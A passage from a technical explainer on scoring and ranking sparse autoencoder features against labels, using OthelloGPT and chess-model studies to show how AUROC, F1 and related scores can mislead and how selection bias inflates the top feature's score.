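Biologists who count bacteria or gene variants have had this problem for longer and have tests designed for it. The truncated rank test, which Wang and colleagues extended to groups of unequal size, first discards an equal share of zeros from each class, as a fraction of the class's size, until the class that fires more often has no zeros left. It then ranks only the remaining values. In the small example, this removes half of each class and leaves {5, 2} against {1, 0}, which gives an AUROC of 1.

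In the paper's calculations and simulations, this test detects real differences more often than the standard test in almost every setting tried, especially when zeros are common. It can do worse when the two terms of the formula have opposite effects. In a comparison of gut bacteria from 26 healthy children and 85 with Crohn's disease, where more than 62.5% of the values were zero, it found several groups of bacteria that the standard tests missed.

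The truncated AUROC would be a poor ranking score on its own. It gives 1 to the feature that fires on 10% of positives and no negatives, but it also gives 1 to a feature that fires on only one positive and no negatives. The test accounts for this difference because its variance depends on how often the feature fires.

*Application of Two-Part Statistics for Comparison of Sequence Variant Counts* describes a test that adds the square of a statistic comparing each class's share of non-zero values to the square of a rank statistic on the non-zero values alone. Opposite differences can't cancel in a sum of squares, so the test could detect the feature with positives at 0 and 2 and negatives at 1, given enough examples. But the sum has no sign, so it doesn't show which class has the higher activations.

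### Other scores

Researchers also rank features by scores that weigh firing and strength differently. Five are common.

Ma and colleagues pick candidate reasoning features mainly by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two class means divided by their pooled standard deviation. On a fixed set of examples, it gives the same ranking as the correlation between activation and label. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) note in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, for a single feature and a yes/no label, the correlation, the difference in class means and the coefficient of a linear probe are rescaled versions of one another. The scaling factor varies between features, so the three can rank features differently. Doubling a feature's activations doubles the difference in means, halves the probe coefficient and leaves the correlation unchanged.

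F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, both measured at one threshold, into $2PR/(P+R)$. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known true features, counts any activation above zero as a detection.

Average precision is the sum, over each step as the threshold is lowered, of the precision at that step multiplied by the recall gained there. It is the usual way of calculating the area under the precision–recall curve.

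Enrichment in the top activations is the share of positives among the $k$ examples with the highest activations. Beattie and colleagues call it Purity@k and use the top 16 image patches.

The last score is the loss of a one-feature logistic probe, which turns the activation $z$ into a probability $\sigma(wz + b)$. The loss is the average negative log of the probability given to the correct class, so lower is better. With classes of equal size, a useless feature has a loss of 0.693.

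### Three invented features

These scores can disagree completely. Imagine 100 positives, 100 negatives and three features:

- Rare has an activation of 10 on 10 positives and is zero everywhere else.
- Switch has an activation of 1 on 80 positives and 20 negatives, and is zero on the rest.
- Dense is never zero. It has an activation of 2 on 90 positives and 10 negatives, 1 on 10 positives and 85 negatives, and 10 on the last 5 negatives.

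| Score | Rare | Switch | Dense | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.85 | Dense, Switch, Rare |
| Cohen's $d$ | 0.47 | 1.49 | 0.25 | Switch, Rare, Dense |
| F1, any activation above zero | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Switch, Dense, Rare |
| Average precision | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.82 | Dense, Switch, Rare |
| Positives among the top 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.45 | Rare, Switch, Dense |
| Probe loss (lower is better) | 0.657 | 0.500 | 0.685 | Switch, Rare, Dense |

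(Where ties cross the boundary of the top 10, the table gives the average over random tie-breaks.)

AUROC favours features that rank most positives above most negatives, even by a small margin. Dense does that, and its five large activations on negatives put only five pairs per positive in the wrong order.

Those five activations sharply worsen Dense's Cohen's $d$ and probe loss, because both depend on activation size. If the SAE had produced 2 instead of 10 on those five negatives, Dense's $d$ would rise from 0.25 to 2.26 and its loss would fall from 0.685 to 0.375, making it the best of the three on both. Its AUROC would rise only from 0.853 to 0.875. Cohen's $d$ and probe loss favour features whose activations are consistent within each class. The plain difference in means, which *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* uses, ranks Rare first simply because its activations are large.

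F1 with a threshold at zero favours features that are active on one class and inactive on the other. Dense is above zero on every example, so it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Raising its threshold to 2 would increase its F1 to 0.88, the highest of the three, so a low F1 at zero may only mean that zero was the wrong threshold.

Average precision favours features with few negatives among their highest activations and, like precision, depends on the class proportions. With a hundred copies of each negative, positives make up about 1% of the data, and the average precisions become 0.11 for Rare, 0.03 for Switch and 0.05 for Dense. Rare moves from last to first, while all three AUROCs stay the same.

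This dependence also affects comparisons between concepts. Beattie and colleagues matched SAE features to ten body parts in fish images and found higher average precision for parts that covered more image patches. They take this to mean that rare structures are harder to rediscover. That may be true, but a random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of positives, so common parts would score higher even if their features were no better.

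Enrichment in the top activations favours features whose strongest activations come mostly from one class, and it ignores weaker activations. In the same study, the researchers compared SAE features with clusters of image patches made by k-means, an older method, on everyday objects. The clusters did slightly better on purity, 0.795 against 0.748, but only 2.6% of the object classes had a cluster with an average precision of at least 0.3, against 26.4% for the SAE. The top patches were a poor guide to how much of the object a cluster covered.

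It is less clear how often such disagreements arise in practice. Ma and colleagues picked the top 100 features in one model by Cohen's $d$, by AUROC and by the ratio of firing rates, and found substantial overlap between the three lists. However, whichever score they ranked by, every feature also had to pass minimum values of $d$ and AUROC and a Mann–Whitney test. These requirements remove features like Rare and Dense, which the scores would rank differently. The lists chosen by AUROC and by firing ratio have the same mean $d$ and mean AUROC, so they may contain almost the same features.

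### One-feature probes on 61 tasks

Probe loss became a standard way to compare dictionaries after Gao and colleagues used it in 2024, fitting a logistic probe to every feature for each of 61 labelled tasks. The best feature's loss fell as their GPT-4 autoencoders trained, even though training used no labels. On GPT-2 small, a 2024 comparison found that SAE features scored much better than the model's own activation coordinates, and that TopK SAEs generally scored better than the older ReLU SAEs. As more features were allowed to fire at once, scores first improved and then got worse.

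Gao and colleagues' probes read each feature's pre-activation, the value before TopK sets all but the largest to zero. This avoids most ties, because pre-activations still rank the examples on which the feature doesn't fire. A feature may therefore score much better with its pre-activations than with its sparse activations, so the two scores aren't comparable. Gao and colleagues also note as a limitation that the test relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural for a model to have.

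Beattie and colleagues divide the loss by the loss of a probe with only an offset and subtract the result from 1, so a score of 0 means the feature adds nothing. On this scale, Rare scores 0.05, Switch 0.28 and Dense 0.01.

More recent evidence suggests that one-feature scores can't determine which of two closely matched dictionaries is better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs that includes probes on the best one feature and on the best ten. Most of the suite's scores ranked SAEs with very different designs similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. Among variants of a single design, the average was 0.08, and the one-feature and ten-feature probes tended to rank the SAEs in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4.

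## Pairs of feature and location

The table of French passages had one column of activations for each feature and a single column of labels. Many searches have more columns of either kind. A researcher might have 64 columns of labels for a board-game model, one for each square, or read a language model's activations after any layer and at any token. These searches rank pairs of a feature and a location, and choosing the top pair means claiming that the feature separates the classes at that location.

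The location in a pair can be part of the label or the place where the researcher reads the activation. When it is part of the label, the researcher compares the same activations with a different label for each square, such as "is square 43 empty?" or "is square 44 empty?". A high score for a labelled square suggests what the feature represents. When the location is where the researcher reads the activation, such as a layer, a token position or an image patch, the labels stay the same and the activations change. A high score for a layer or token suggests where the model holds the information.

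The number of candidates is the number of features times the number of locations. A dictionary of 1,024 features gives 1,024 candidates for one label. If the labels describe 64 squares with three possible states each, there are 192 labels and 1,024 × 192 = 196,608 candidates. Repeating the search at eight layers raises the total to about 1.6 million. (Each layer usually has its own SAE, so more layers mean more features, but the total is the same.) The more pairs are searched, the more selection bias inflates the highest score.

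### The board inside OthelloGPT

Much of the work on such pairs uses OthelloGPT, because a short program can label every square of every board correctly. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer language model that predicts the next legal move in the board game Othello. It was trained on 20 million games written as lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the existence of a board (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*).

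Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The four centre squares start occupied, and an occupied square never becomes empty.

Each square is empty, holds a disc of the player to move, or holds a disc of the opponent. Researchers label discs "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white because linear probes predict the board state much more accurately with those labels. With three possible states for each of the 64 squares, there are 64 × 3 = 192 square-states, each of which can serve as a yes/no label.

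The model does represent these states. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a three-way linear probe for each square on 50,000 games, and the probes were 99.4% accurate on 10,000 others. After they removed the probes' directions from the activations, retrained probes did no better than chance. So if no SAE feature matches a square, the SAE has probably divided the information in some other way.

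### The top 50 for each seed

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained their own OthelloGPT and compared SAEs trained from ten random seeds. They used AUROC to measure how well each feature classified the state of each square. For each seed they kept the top 50 features with an AUROC above 0.7, then counted how often each square appeared among them. These 50 entries are presumably pairs of a feature and a square, since a feature alone doesn't specify a square. Ten seeds give at most 500 entries per layer, or about eight per square on average.

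The squares that appeared most often were at the corners and edges at layer 1, and in the centre and along the edges at layers 2 and 4. Du and colleagues suggest that the model captures the shape of the board early on, and that later layers may track the central discs, which flip often.

The paper doesn't specify which boards were used to rank the features, how many there were, or whether the reported counts come from different boards. The ten seeds show that the maps don't depend on one training run of the SAE. But if all ten dictionaries were scored on the same boards, any quirk of those boards would appear in all ten rankings.

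### Stable discs on 104,000 boards

Du and colleagues also searched for features that track stability, a strategic idea in Othello: a disc is stable if no later move can flip it. They took 104,000 boards, 52 from each of 2,000 games, and labelled each occupied square using three rules. A corner is stable, an edge square next to a stable square is stable, and an interior square is stable if all eight of its neighbours are.

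These labels don't quite match the idea of a stable disc. The edge rule ignores colour, so a white disc beside a black corner counts as stable even if Black can flip it by playing on its other side. The interior rule may never apply, because at least three neighbours of any interior square are also interior. If the code works outwards from the corners, no interior square can be the first to qualify. Only the 28 edge squares could then be labelled stable, and every square in the paper's lists of top scores is on the edge.

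For each feature and square, the researchers counted how often the feature was above zero when the square was stable and when it wasn't. They calculated F1 and AUROC from these counts, so the strength of the activation played no part, and AUROC reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p-q)$. They then counted the pairs above 0.8 at each layer. Adding up their published counts for the first seed gives:

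| Layer | Pairs above 0.8 | Different features | Pairs from the most frequent feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 46 | 8 | 23 |
| 4 | 47 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 18 | 2 | 13 |
| 6 | 16 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

(The published counts are inconsistent for a few pairs, so these totals may be slightly off.)

Du and colleagues conclude that layers 2 to 4 learn stability and that the other layers probably represent other things. The second seed also has the most pairs at layer 4, but it has more pairs at layers 1, 5 and 8 than the first seed. They don't describe using separate boards to rank the pairs and to report their scores, so the scores may come from the same boards used to rank these pairs highest.

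### One feature, many rows

The 45 pairs at layer 2 come from only four features, so they are less evidence than their number suggests. One feature accounts for 24 squares. The other three cover seven squares each, and their published scores are highest at a corner. Feature 850, for example, scores 0.950 on one corner, then 0.905, 0.886, 0.870 and 0.856 on the next four squares along the edge.

A feature that only detected a disc in that corner would produce this pattern. Suppose the corner is occupied on 30% of boards, the square next to it counts as stable on 20%, and the one after that on 10%, in each case because of this corner. Out of every 100 boards, the feature fires on all 20 where the neighbouring square is stable ($p = 1$) and on 10 of the other 80 ($q = 0.125$), so its AUROC for that square is 0.94. The same calculation gives 0.89 for the next square along. All these rows repeat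 one finding about the corner because their labels overlap.

Du and colleagues similarly suggest that their stability features may be made up of simpler ones for edges and corners. Reporting the number of different features beside the number of pairs would show such repetition, and so would listing each feature only at its best square.

### Labels that follow the move number

Feature 349 scores above 0.8 on 26 squares at layer 4. These squares make up nearly the whole edge, so the feature probably doesn't detect a single corner. It might track how far the game has progressed.

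A feature can score well this way without carrying any information about particular squares. Imagine one whose activation is the number of moves left, and suppose a square is equally likely to fill at any point in the game. Let $t$ be the share of the game already played. Among boards where the square is occupied, $t$ has density $2t$. Among boards where it is empty, the density is $2(1-t)$, and the share of those boards earlier than $t$ is $2t - t^2$. The AUROC for "this square is empty" is the chance that a random empty board comes earlier than a random occupied one:

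$$\int_0^1 2t\,(2t - t^2)\,dt = \tfrac{4}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

This clock feature would pass the 0.7 cutoff on all 60 squares that start empty, so it could fill a list of 50 pairs by itself.

Stability has the same weakness, since under these rules a stable square stays stable. Suppose a square becomes stable at a random point in the second half of the game. A feature that switches on two-thirds of the way through the game and stays on would have $p = 0.89$ and $q = 0.15$, for an AUROC of 0.87, which is higher than any score published for Feature 349. This doesn't prove that Feature 349 only tracks how far the game has progressed. Testing that would require comparing boards at the same move number, and Du and colleagues report no such comparison.

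In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in chess models. They tried to reconstruct the board from SAE features at the first layer of a chess model, where linear probes recover very little information about the board. The F1 score was 0.01 when they ignored pieces still on their starting squares and 0.52 when they included them. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so a feature that tracks position in the text can predict where they are.

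They also trained SAEs on a chess model with random weights. The best single feature for "the player to move has a queen" had an F1 of 0.93, against 0.96 in the trained model. For "there is a fork" (one piece attacking two others), the F1 was 0.07 with random weights and 0.38 in the trained model. The fork result is therefore rather stronger evidence of what the trained model has learned than the queen result, which is weak evidence.

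Matching the examples in the two classes can remove this problem. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tried to detect illegal moves from OthelloGPT's activations. They compared each illegal move with a legal one at the same point in the same game, and used 20 games for each move number from 10 to 34. The move number therefore has the same distribution in both classes and can't separate them.

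### Nine matches out of 180

A year before Du and colleagues, another researcher counted the square-states that had a good match among an SAE's 1,024 features. The researcher left out the four centre squares, where even linear probes had an AUROC below 0.9, which left 180 square-states (60 squares × 3 states). Only 9 had a feature with an AUROC above 0.9, and all 9 were for "empty". The best feature for an occupied square reached 0.86, on a corner, where discs never flip.

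The result depended a good deal on how the researcher trained the SAE and on which layer. The first search used layer 6. The same researcher later found up to 30 matches at layer 3, and *Research Report* (Quaisley, 2024) gives the best count from that work as 33. Quaisley then tried other ways of making features sparse, also at layer 3, and counted matches above 0.9 for the best SAE of each kind. The standard method gave 29, and the others gave between 21 and 45. An SAE trained with no pressure towards sparsity had one.

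Quaisley calls the threshold of 0.9 somewhat arbitrary. At 0.85, the first search would have found a match for an occupied corner, contradicting the claim that every match was for an empty square. The stability results depend even more on the threshold. Above 0.8, layers 2 and 4 have almost the same number of pairs, 45 and 47. Above 0.85, layer 2 has at least 20, but layer 4 has only 5. Someone using the higher cutoff would probably have concluded that layer 2 represents stability much better than layer 4.

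Limiting the length of the list causes a different problem, because pairs that score above the cutoff can still be left out. If a layer has 200 pairs above 0.7 and the list holds 50, a square can be missing from the map even though several features track it well. Du and colleagues applied both limits, so a square with a low count may have had no good features, or only features that narrowly missed the top 50. Publishing the best score for each square, or counts at several cutoffs, would distinguish these cases.

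### Features for several squares at once

Counting matches for single squares may also be the wrong test. Othello's rules tend to produce lines of same-coloured discs, and Quaisley suggests that the model, and therefore the SAE, may represent such patterns instead of individual squares. One feature in the earlier search seemed to fire when five adjacent squares in a column were all white.

Such a feature would have a low AUROC because of the ceiling for rare features. Suppose it fires exactly when three particular squares are all "mine", which happens on 10% of boards, and that each of those squares is "mine" on 40% of boards. For each square, the feature fires on a quarter of the positives, so its AUROC is only 0.625, below every cutoff discussed so far.

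Karvonen and colleagues designed a test with this in mind. They count a feature as on when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum. On 1,000 games, they listed for each feature every square-state that it predicted with a precision of at least 0.95. They then went through 1,000 other games and marked a square as "mine" or "theirs" whenever a feature with that square-state on its list was on. Comparing the result with the real board gives the reconstruction score, an F1. They also calculated coverage, which takes the best single feature's F1 for each square-state and averages over all of them. The best results were:

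| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

So the features of a good Othello SAE together encode nearly the whole board, even though the best feature for a single square is often mediocre. This supports the objection fairly strongly. The figures are somewhat inflated, since Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and also took the best of ten activation thresholds, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap between 0.08 and 0.95.

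But the gap between coverage and reconstruction may be smaller than it looks. Cao and colleagues found that the scoring code for Othello divides by all 192 square-states but leaves the 64 "empty" ones out of the sum, so coverage can't exceed 0.667. If the 0.52 came from the same calculation, the average F1 over the other 128 states would be about 0.78.

In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) worked in the opposite direction, starting from the features of a model that plays on a 6×6 board. Zhang fitted each feature with a decision tree that predicts when the feature fires from yes/no facts about the game. The trees described 35.8% of SAE features almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99) at the first layer, but only 6.8% at the sixth and last layer. Zhang takes this to mean that deeper layers form more complex features. The earlier search is consistent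 with this, since it found more single-square matches at layer 3 than at layer 6.

### Comparing one square with another

Readers can use a map of scores across the board to compare squares, but some squares have far fewer positives than others. Class proportions don't affect the value of AUROC, as shown earlier, but they do affect how much it varies by chance. With 5,050 boards and no ties, the null standard deviation is 0.008 for a label that splits the boards evenly and 0.041 for a label with only 50 positives. The best of a thousand unrelated features will therefore tend to score higher on the rare label. In a list that mixes squares, states with few positives can reach the top by chance alone.

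Boards from one game aren't independent either, so a corner that fills in only 40 of the games supplies about 40 independent examples, however many boards show it. (For the same reason, any held-out split should keep whole games together.)

F1 has the opposite bias and, like average precision, tends to be higher for common states. A feature that is always on has an F1 of 0.62 for a state found on 45% of boards and 0.10 for one found on 5%.

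The games can also be unevenly distributed across openings. Othello's four opening moves are equivalent by symmetry, so in random play each should begin a quarter of the games. In a public dataset of 990,623 games, Cao and colleagues found that the opening e6 began only 10.8% of them. The file lists the games in alphabetical order and stops at 45 megabytes, which cuts off most of the games with that opening. Cao and colleagues point out that totals for each square can therefore be asymmetric for reasons unrelated to the model.

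### Choosing a location or pooling over all of them

When the location is where a feature's activation is read, one can pool each feature's activations over all locations before scoring, instead of scoring each location separately. For a dictionary of 1,024 features read at 60 token positions, pooling reduces the number of candidates from 61,440 to 1,024.

Which works better depends on whether the information is always in the same place. Suppose a feature fires on 2% of tokens at random. On 80% of positive examples, it also fires at one informative position. All its activations have the same strength, so only whether it fires matters. Its AUROC would be:

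| Informative position | Read at one fixed position | Maximum over 60 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the tenth token | 0.89 (at the tenth token) | 0.62 |
| Different in every example | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Pooling worsens the separation in the first case because the feature fires at random somewhere in 70% of the negatives. In the second case, no single position is useful, and pooling recovers at least part of the signal. Searching all 60 positions would find the tenth token in the first case, but it would mean testing 60 times as many candidates.

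Choosing a location also makes sense only if the location means the same thing in every example. Square 43 is the same square on every board, but patch 43 might show a wing in one butterfly photograph and the background in another. Beattie and colleagues therefore had good reason to take each feature's maximum over all 384 patches.

Researchers can pool labels too. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues used 768 labels that each covered a particular piece on a particular square, but only one for whether any piece on the board was pinned (unable to move without exposing its king). Broader labels suit some features, such as one that fired when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. A search over labels for single squares would probably have missed it.

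Researchers can often fix the location in advance instead of searching for it. In written chess games, Karvonen and colleagues read the activations only at the full stop after each move number, because the board position is unclear partway through a move such as "Nf3". Cao and colleagues chose layer 5 of OthelloGPT after finding that board probes were about equally accurate at layers 5, 6 and 7 (between 99.40% and 99.48%). They also scored each game at the move in question instead of taking the highest value nearby. None of these choices depended on how well a feature separated the classes, so they added no candidates to the search.

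## Selection bias: why the best score is too high

How much a larger search inflates the highest score depends mainly on the number of labelled examples. For features unrelated to the label, the inflation is fairly easy to calculate.

### Fixed features and winners

Let $A_j$ be the true AUROC of feature $j$, its score on an unlimited supply of examples like the labelled ones, and let $\hat{A}_j$ be its score on the labelled examples. If the researcher picks feature $j$ before seeing any labels, $\hat{A}_j$ is unbiased, because it is the mean over all positive-negative pairs and each pair scores $A_j$ points on average.

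A search instead picks the feature with the highest $\hat{A}_j$. Call it $\hat\jmath$. The selection bias is the average amount by which its score exceeds its true value:

$$\text{selection bias} = E\big[\hat{A}_{\hat\jmath} - A_{\hat\jmath}\big].$$

Suppose there are only two features, with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.76, and that chance moves each score up or down by 0.05 with equal probability. There are four equally likely outcomes:

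| Feature 1's score | Feature 2's score | Winner | Winner's score | Winner's true AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The winner scores 0.815 on average, but its true AUROC averages 0.79, so the selection bias is 0.025. The bias arises because a feature is more likely to win when chance has raised its score, even though neither feature's score is biased on its own.

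*Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about choosing the best of several treatments in an experiment, points out that people measure this excess in different ways. One is to subtract the best true value available from the winner's average score, which here gives 0.815 − 0.80 = 0.015. This difference is never negative, because the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages (Jensen's inequality). The other 0.01 of the 0.025 excess is regret, the loss from sometimes choosing the worse feature. Someone naming a feature needs the 0.025, since the claim is about that feature, but someone asking how well a dictionary can match a concept may care more about the 0.015.

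The bias is a reason to distrust the top feature's score, but not necessarily a reason to choose a different feature. If chance affects all the features' scores about equally, the feature with the highest score is still the most likely to be the best.

Economists call this effect the winner's curse. When companies bid for drilling rights, each estimates the same unknown amount of oil, and the highest bid tends to come from the company that overestimated most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives figures from a review. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan leases, the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some of the profit that theory predicted. More bidders make a large overestimate more likely, just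 as more features do.

### The best of many noise features

Suppose all $m$ features are unrelated to the label, independent of one another and free of ties. Each score then roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and the null standard deviation $\sigma_0$ given earlier.

The highest of the $m$ scores is less than $x$ standard deviations above 0.5 only if all of them are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^m$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, $m\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}$, where $\phi$ is the normal density. Its mean is

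$$\kappa_m = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, m\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx, \qquad E[\text{best AUROC}] \approx 0.5 + \kappa_m\,\sigma_0.$$

A computer can evaluate the integral. A common shortcut, $\sqrt{2\ln m}$, gives 4.41 for 16,384 features, but the correct value is 3.97.

| Candidates | $\kappa_m$ | Best AUROC, 10 per class | 50 per class | 500 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
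| 10 | 1.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 16,384 | 3.97 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 1,048,576 | 4.87 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The fourth row represents a dictionary of a common size, and the last pairs the same dictionary with 64 locations, such as the squares of a board. Every candidate has a true AUROC of 0.5, so anything above that is selection bias.

The number of labels affects the bias much more than the number of candidates does. With 50 examples per class, searching 64 times as many candidates adds only 0.05 to the best score. Using ten times as many labels reduces the bias for 16,384 features from 0.23 to 0.07.

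The normal approximation slightly exaggerates the extremes. With a million candidates and 50 examples per class, the exact average is closer to 0.77. With 10 examples per class, the approximation gives an impossible 1.14 for a million candidates, so the larger searches in that column need an exact count.

With 10 positive and 10 negative examples, an unrelated feature is equally likely to have its ten highest values on any of the 184,756 possible sets of 10 examples. Only one of these sets consists of the ten positives, so the feature separates the classes perfectly with probability 1/184,756. Among 1,048,576 independent unrelated features, about six will do so on average, and the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. If the researcher also accepts features for which every negative scores higher than every positive, the expected number is about eleven.

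### Correlated features and ties

Real features are neither independent nor free of ties, and both facts usually make the bias smaller than in the table.

Two identical features count as one candidate, and two similar features count as between one and two. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the expected maximum is $\kappa_m\sqrt{1-\rho}$ standard deviations above 0.5. With $\rho = 0.5$ and 50 examples per class, the best of 16,384 noise features would average 0.66, compared with 0.73 for independent features.

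The correlated part of the error doesn't disappear. Suppose the French passages in a small sample happen to be longer than the others. Pooling by maximum gives longer passages more chances to produce a high value, so many unrelated features would score above 0.5. This would average out over many samples, but in any one sample it could raise scores across the whole ranking.

Ties reduce the number of features that could get the top score. If 15,360 of the 16,384 features are zero on 95 of 100 examples and the other 1,024 have no ties, the best noise feature scores about 0.69 on average. In the case with 20 examples, a feature that fires on fewer than ten of them can't separate the classes perfectly. If it fires on ten or more, and the only ties are at zero, its chance of separating them perfectly is still 1 in 184,756.

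These figures help in interpreting the OthelloGPT scores for stable discs. Du and colleagues used 2,000 games. Even if a square became stable in only 50 of them, and each game counted as a single example, the best of a million noise pairs would score about 0.70 on average. Their cutoff was 0.8, so selection bias alone probably doesn't explain the pairs above it. Overlapping labels and features that track the move number are more serious problems for these scores.

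### When some features track the label

In a real dictionary, at least some features are related to the label. Suppose the true AUROCs follow a normal distribution across features, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and that chance adds an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each score. Given its measured score, a feature's expected true AUROC is

$$E[A_j \mid \hat{A}_j] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,\big(\hat{A}_j - \mu\big).$$

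The fraction is the share of the variation between measured scores that reflects real differences. If the fraction is 0.4, a feature with a measured score 0.30 above average has a true score only about 0.12 above average. The winner's measured score averages $\mu + \kappa_m\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, so its selection bias is $\kappa_m\,\sigma^2/\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$.

Take 16,384 features with $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.05$, so that about 95% of the true AUROCs are between 0.4 and 0.6, and use the null standard deviation for $\sigma$:

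| | 50 per class | 500 per class |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation that is real | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Winner's measured AUROC | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Winner's true AUROC | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Selection bias | 0.17 | 0.02 |

With more labels, the reported score falls even though the chosen feature is better. A researcher who compared the two searches by their top scores would prefer the one with fewer labels.

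*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested a version of this model on a different search. Language models rewrote their own instructions, usually four versions at a time, and kept a version if it scored better on a small set of questions. The paper compared each winner's advantage over its group on those questions with its advantage on other questions. When the small set had 16 questions, 1% to 51% of the measured advantage remained on the other questions, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and several question counts, the formula's prediction of this share was off by 6.4 percentage points on average.

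The formula was less accurate where the true effects were far from normally distributed. A few very bad rewrites made the real differences between versions look larger than they usually were, so the formula overestimated how much of the advantage would remain.

SAE features probably depart from the normal model in the opposite direction, with most features near 0.5 for a given label and perhaps a few near 1. Suppose one feature has a true AUROC of 0.95 and the others are noise. With 50 examples per class, its score varies by only about 0.02, while the best noise feature averages 0.73. The good feature almost always scores highest, so its score has very little selection bias, and shrinking it towards 0.5 would be a mistake. But if ten independent features all had a true AUROC of 0.90, the best would score about 0.95.

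Selection bias is therefore worst when no feature matches the concept. The search still returns the highest-scoring feature, and with 50 examples per class and a dictionary of 16,384 features, its score could be 0.73 by chance alone.

### Why the top of the list changes

Scoring the same features on new labelled examples usually changes the order of the top-ranked ones. Those features ranked highly partly by chance, and there is no reason to expect the same luck on new examples.

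In the example with 50 examples per class, the winner's expected score on 100 new examples is 0.63. About 740 of the 16,384 features would score higher, so the winner would typically rank around 740th. With 500 examples per class, it would typically rank about fifth. Two groups could correctly follow the same procedure on the same dictionary and name different features because they used different small samples.

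In *Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction*, Becker, Neidert and colleagues (2026) computed 1,284 measurements from the brain scans of each of 60 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive tumour. They divided the patients into five parts, left out one part at a time and picked the 25 measurements most strongly related to early death among the rest. They ran the whole procedure three times, which gave 15 lists. Only one measurement, the surface area of the tumour, appeared in at least 13 of them. Most of the measurements in one list were missing from others, even though each list came from four-fifths of the same patients. Entirely new patients would presumably have changed the lists more.

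The same regression to the mean can be mistaken for a real effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a hypothetical experiment in which a group of neurons shows no overall change after a manipulation. The researchers then split the neurons by their activity beforehand and find that the two groups respond differently. But neurons chosen for low readings will tend to have higher readings next time, even if the manipulation has no effect.

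### Gene-expression classifiers

Around 2000, biologists had a problem very similar to the one SAEs now pose. They could measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, but had only 10 to 100 samples with known diagnoses. Several groups reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumours almost without error.

*Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) showed that much of this success came from how the researchers had measured the error. Xiong and colleagues, for example, had split their samples into training and test sets 200 times, but only after using all the samples to choose the genes, so the labels of the test samples had influenced the choice.

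Ambroise and McLachlan repeated such analyses on two public datasets, one with 62 colon tissue samples and 2,000 genes, the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. With three selected genes, the usual cross-validation gave an error of 6.5% for colon tissue and zero for leukaemia. When they repeated the gene selection inside every round of cross-validation, the errors were about 15% and 5%. They attribute the smaller bias for leukaemia to its two types being easier to tell apart.

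They also shuffled the colon labels 20 times to remove any real connection between genes and labels. A classifier using eight selected genes still had a cross-validated error of only about 10%, and with 128 genes the error was close to zero. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%, as expected from uninformative labels.

*Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes a milder form of this mistake. A researcher uses only the training samples to produce several sets of genes, then reports the result for whichever set does best on the validation samples. That result is biased upward because the same samples were used to choose the set. Someone who tries several layers or pooling rules and reports the one with the highest AUROC on the held-out examples makes the same mistake. Choosing among five options inflates the score much less than choosing among 16,384, but still inflates it.

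### Double dipping in neuroscience

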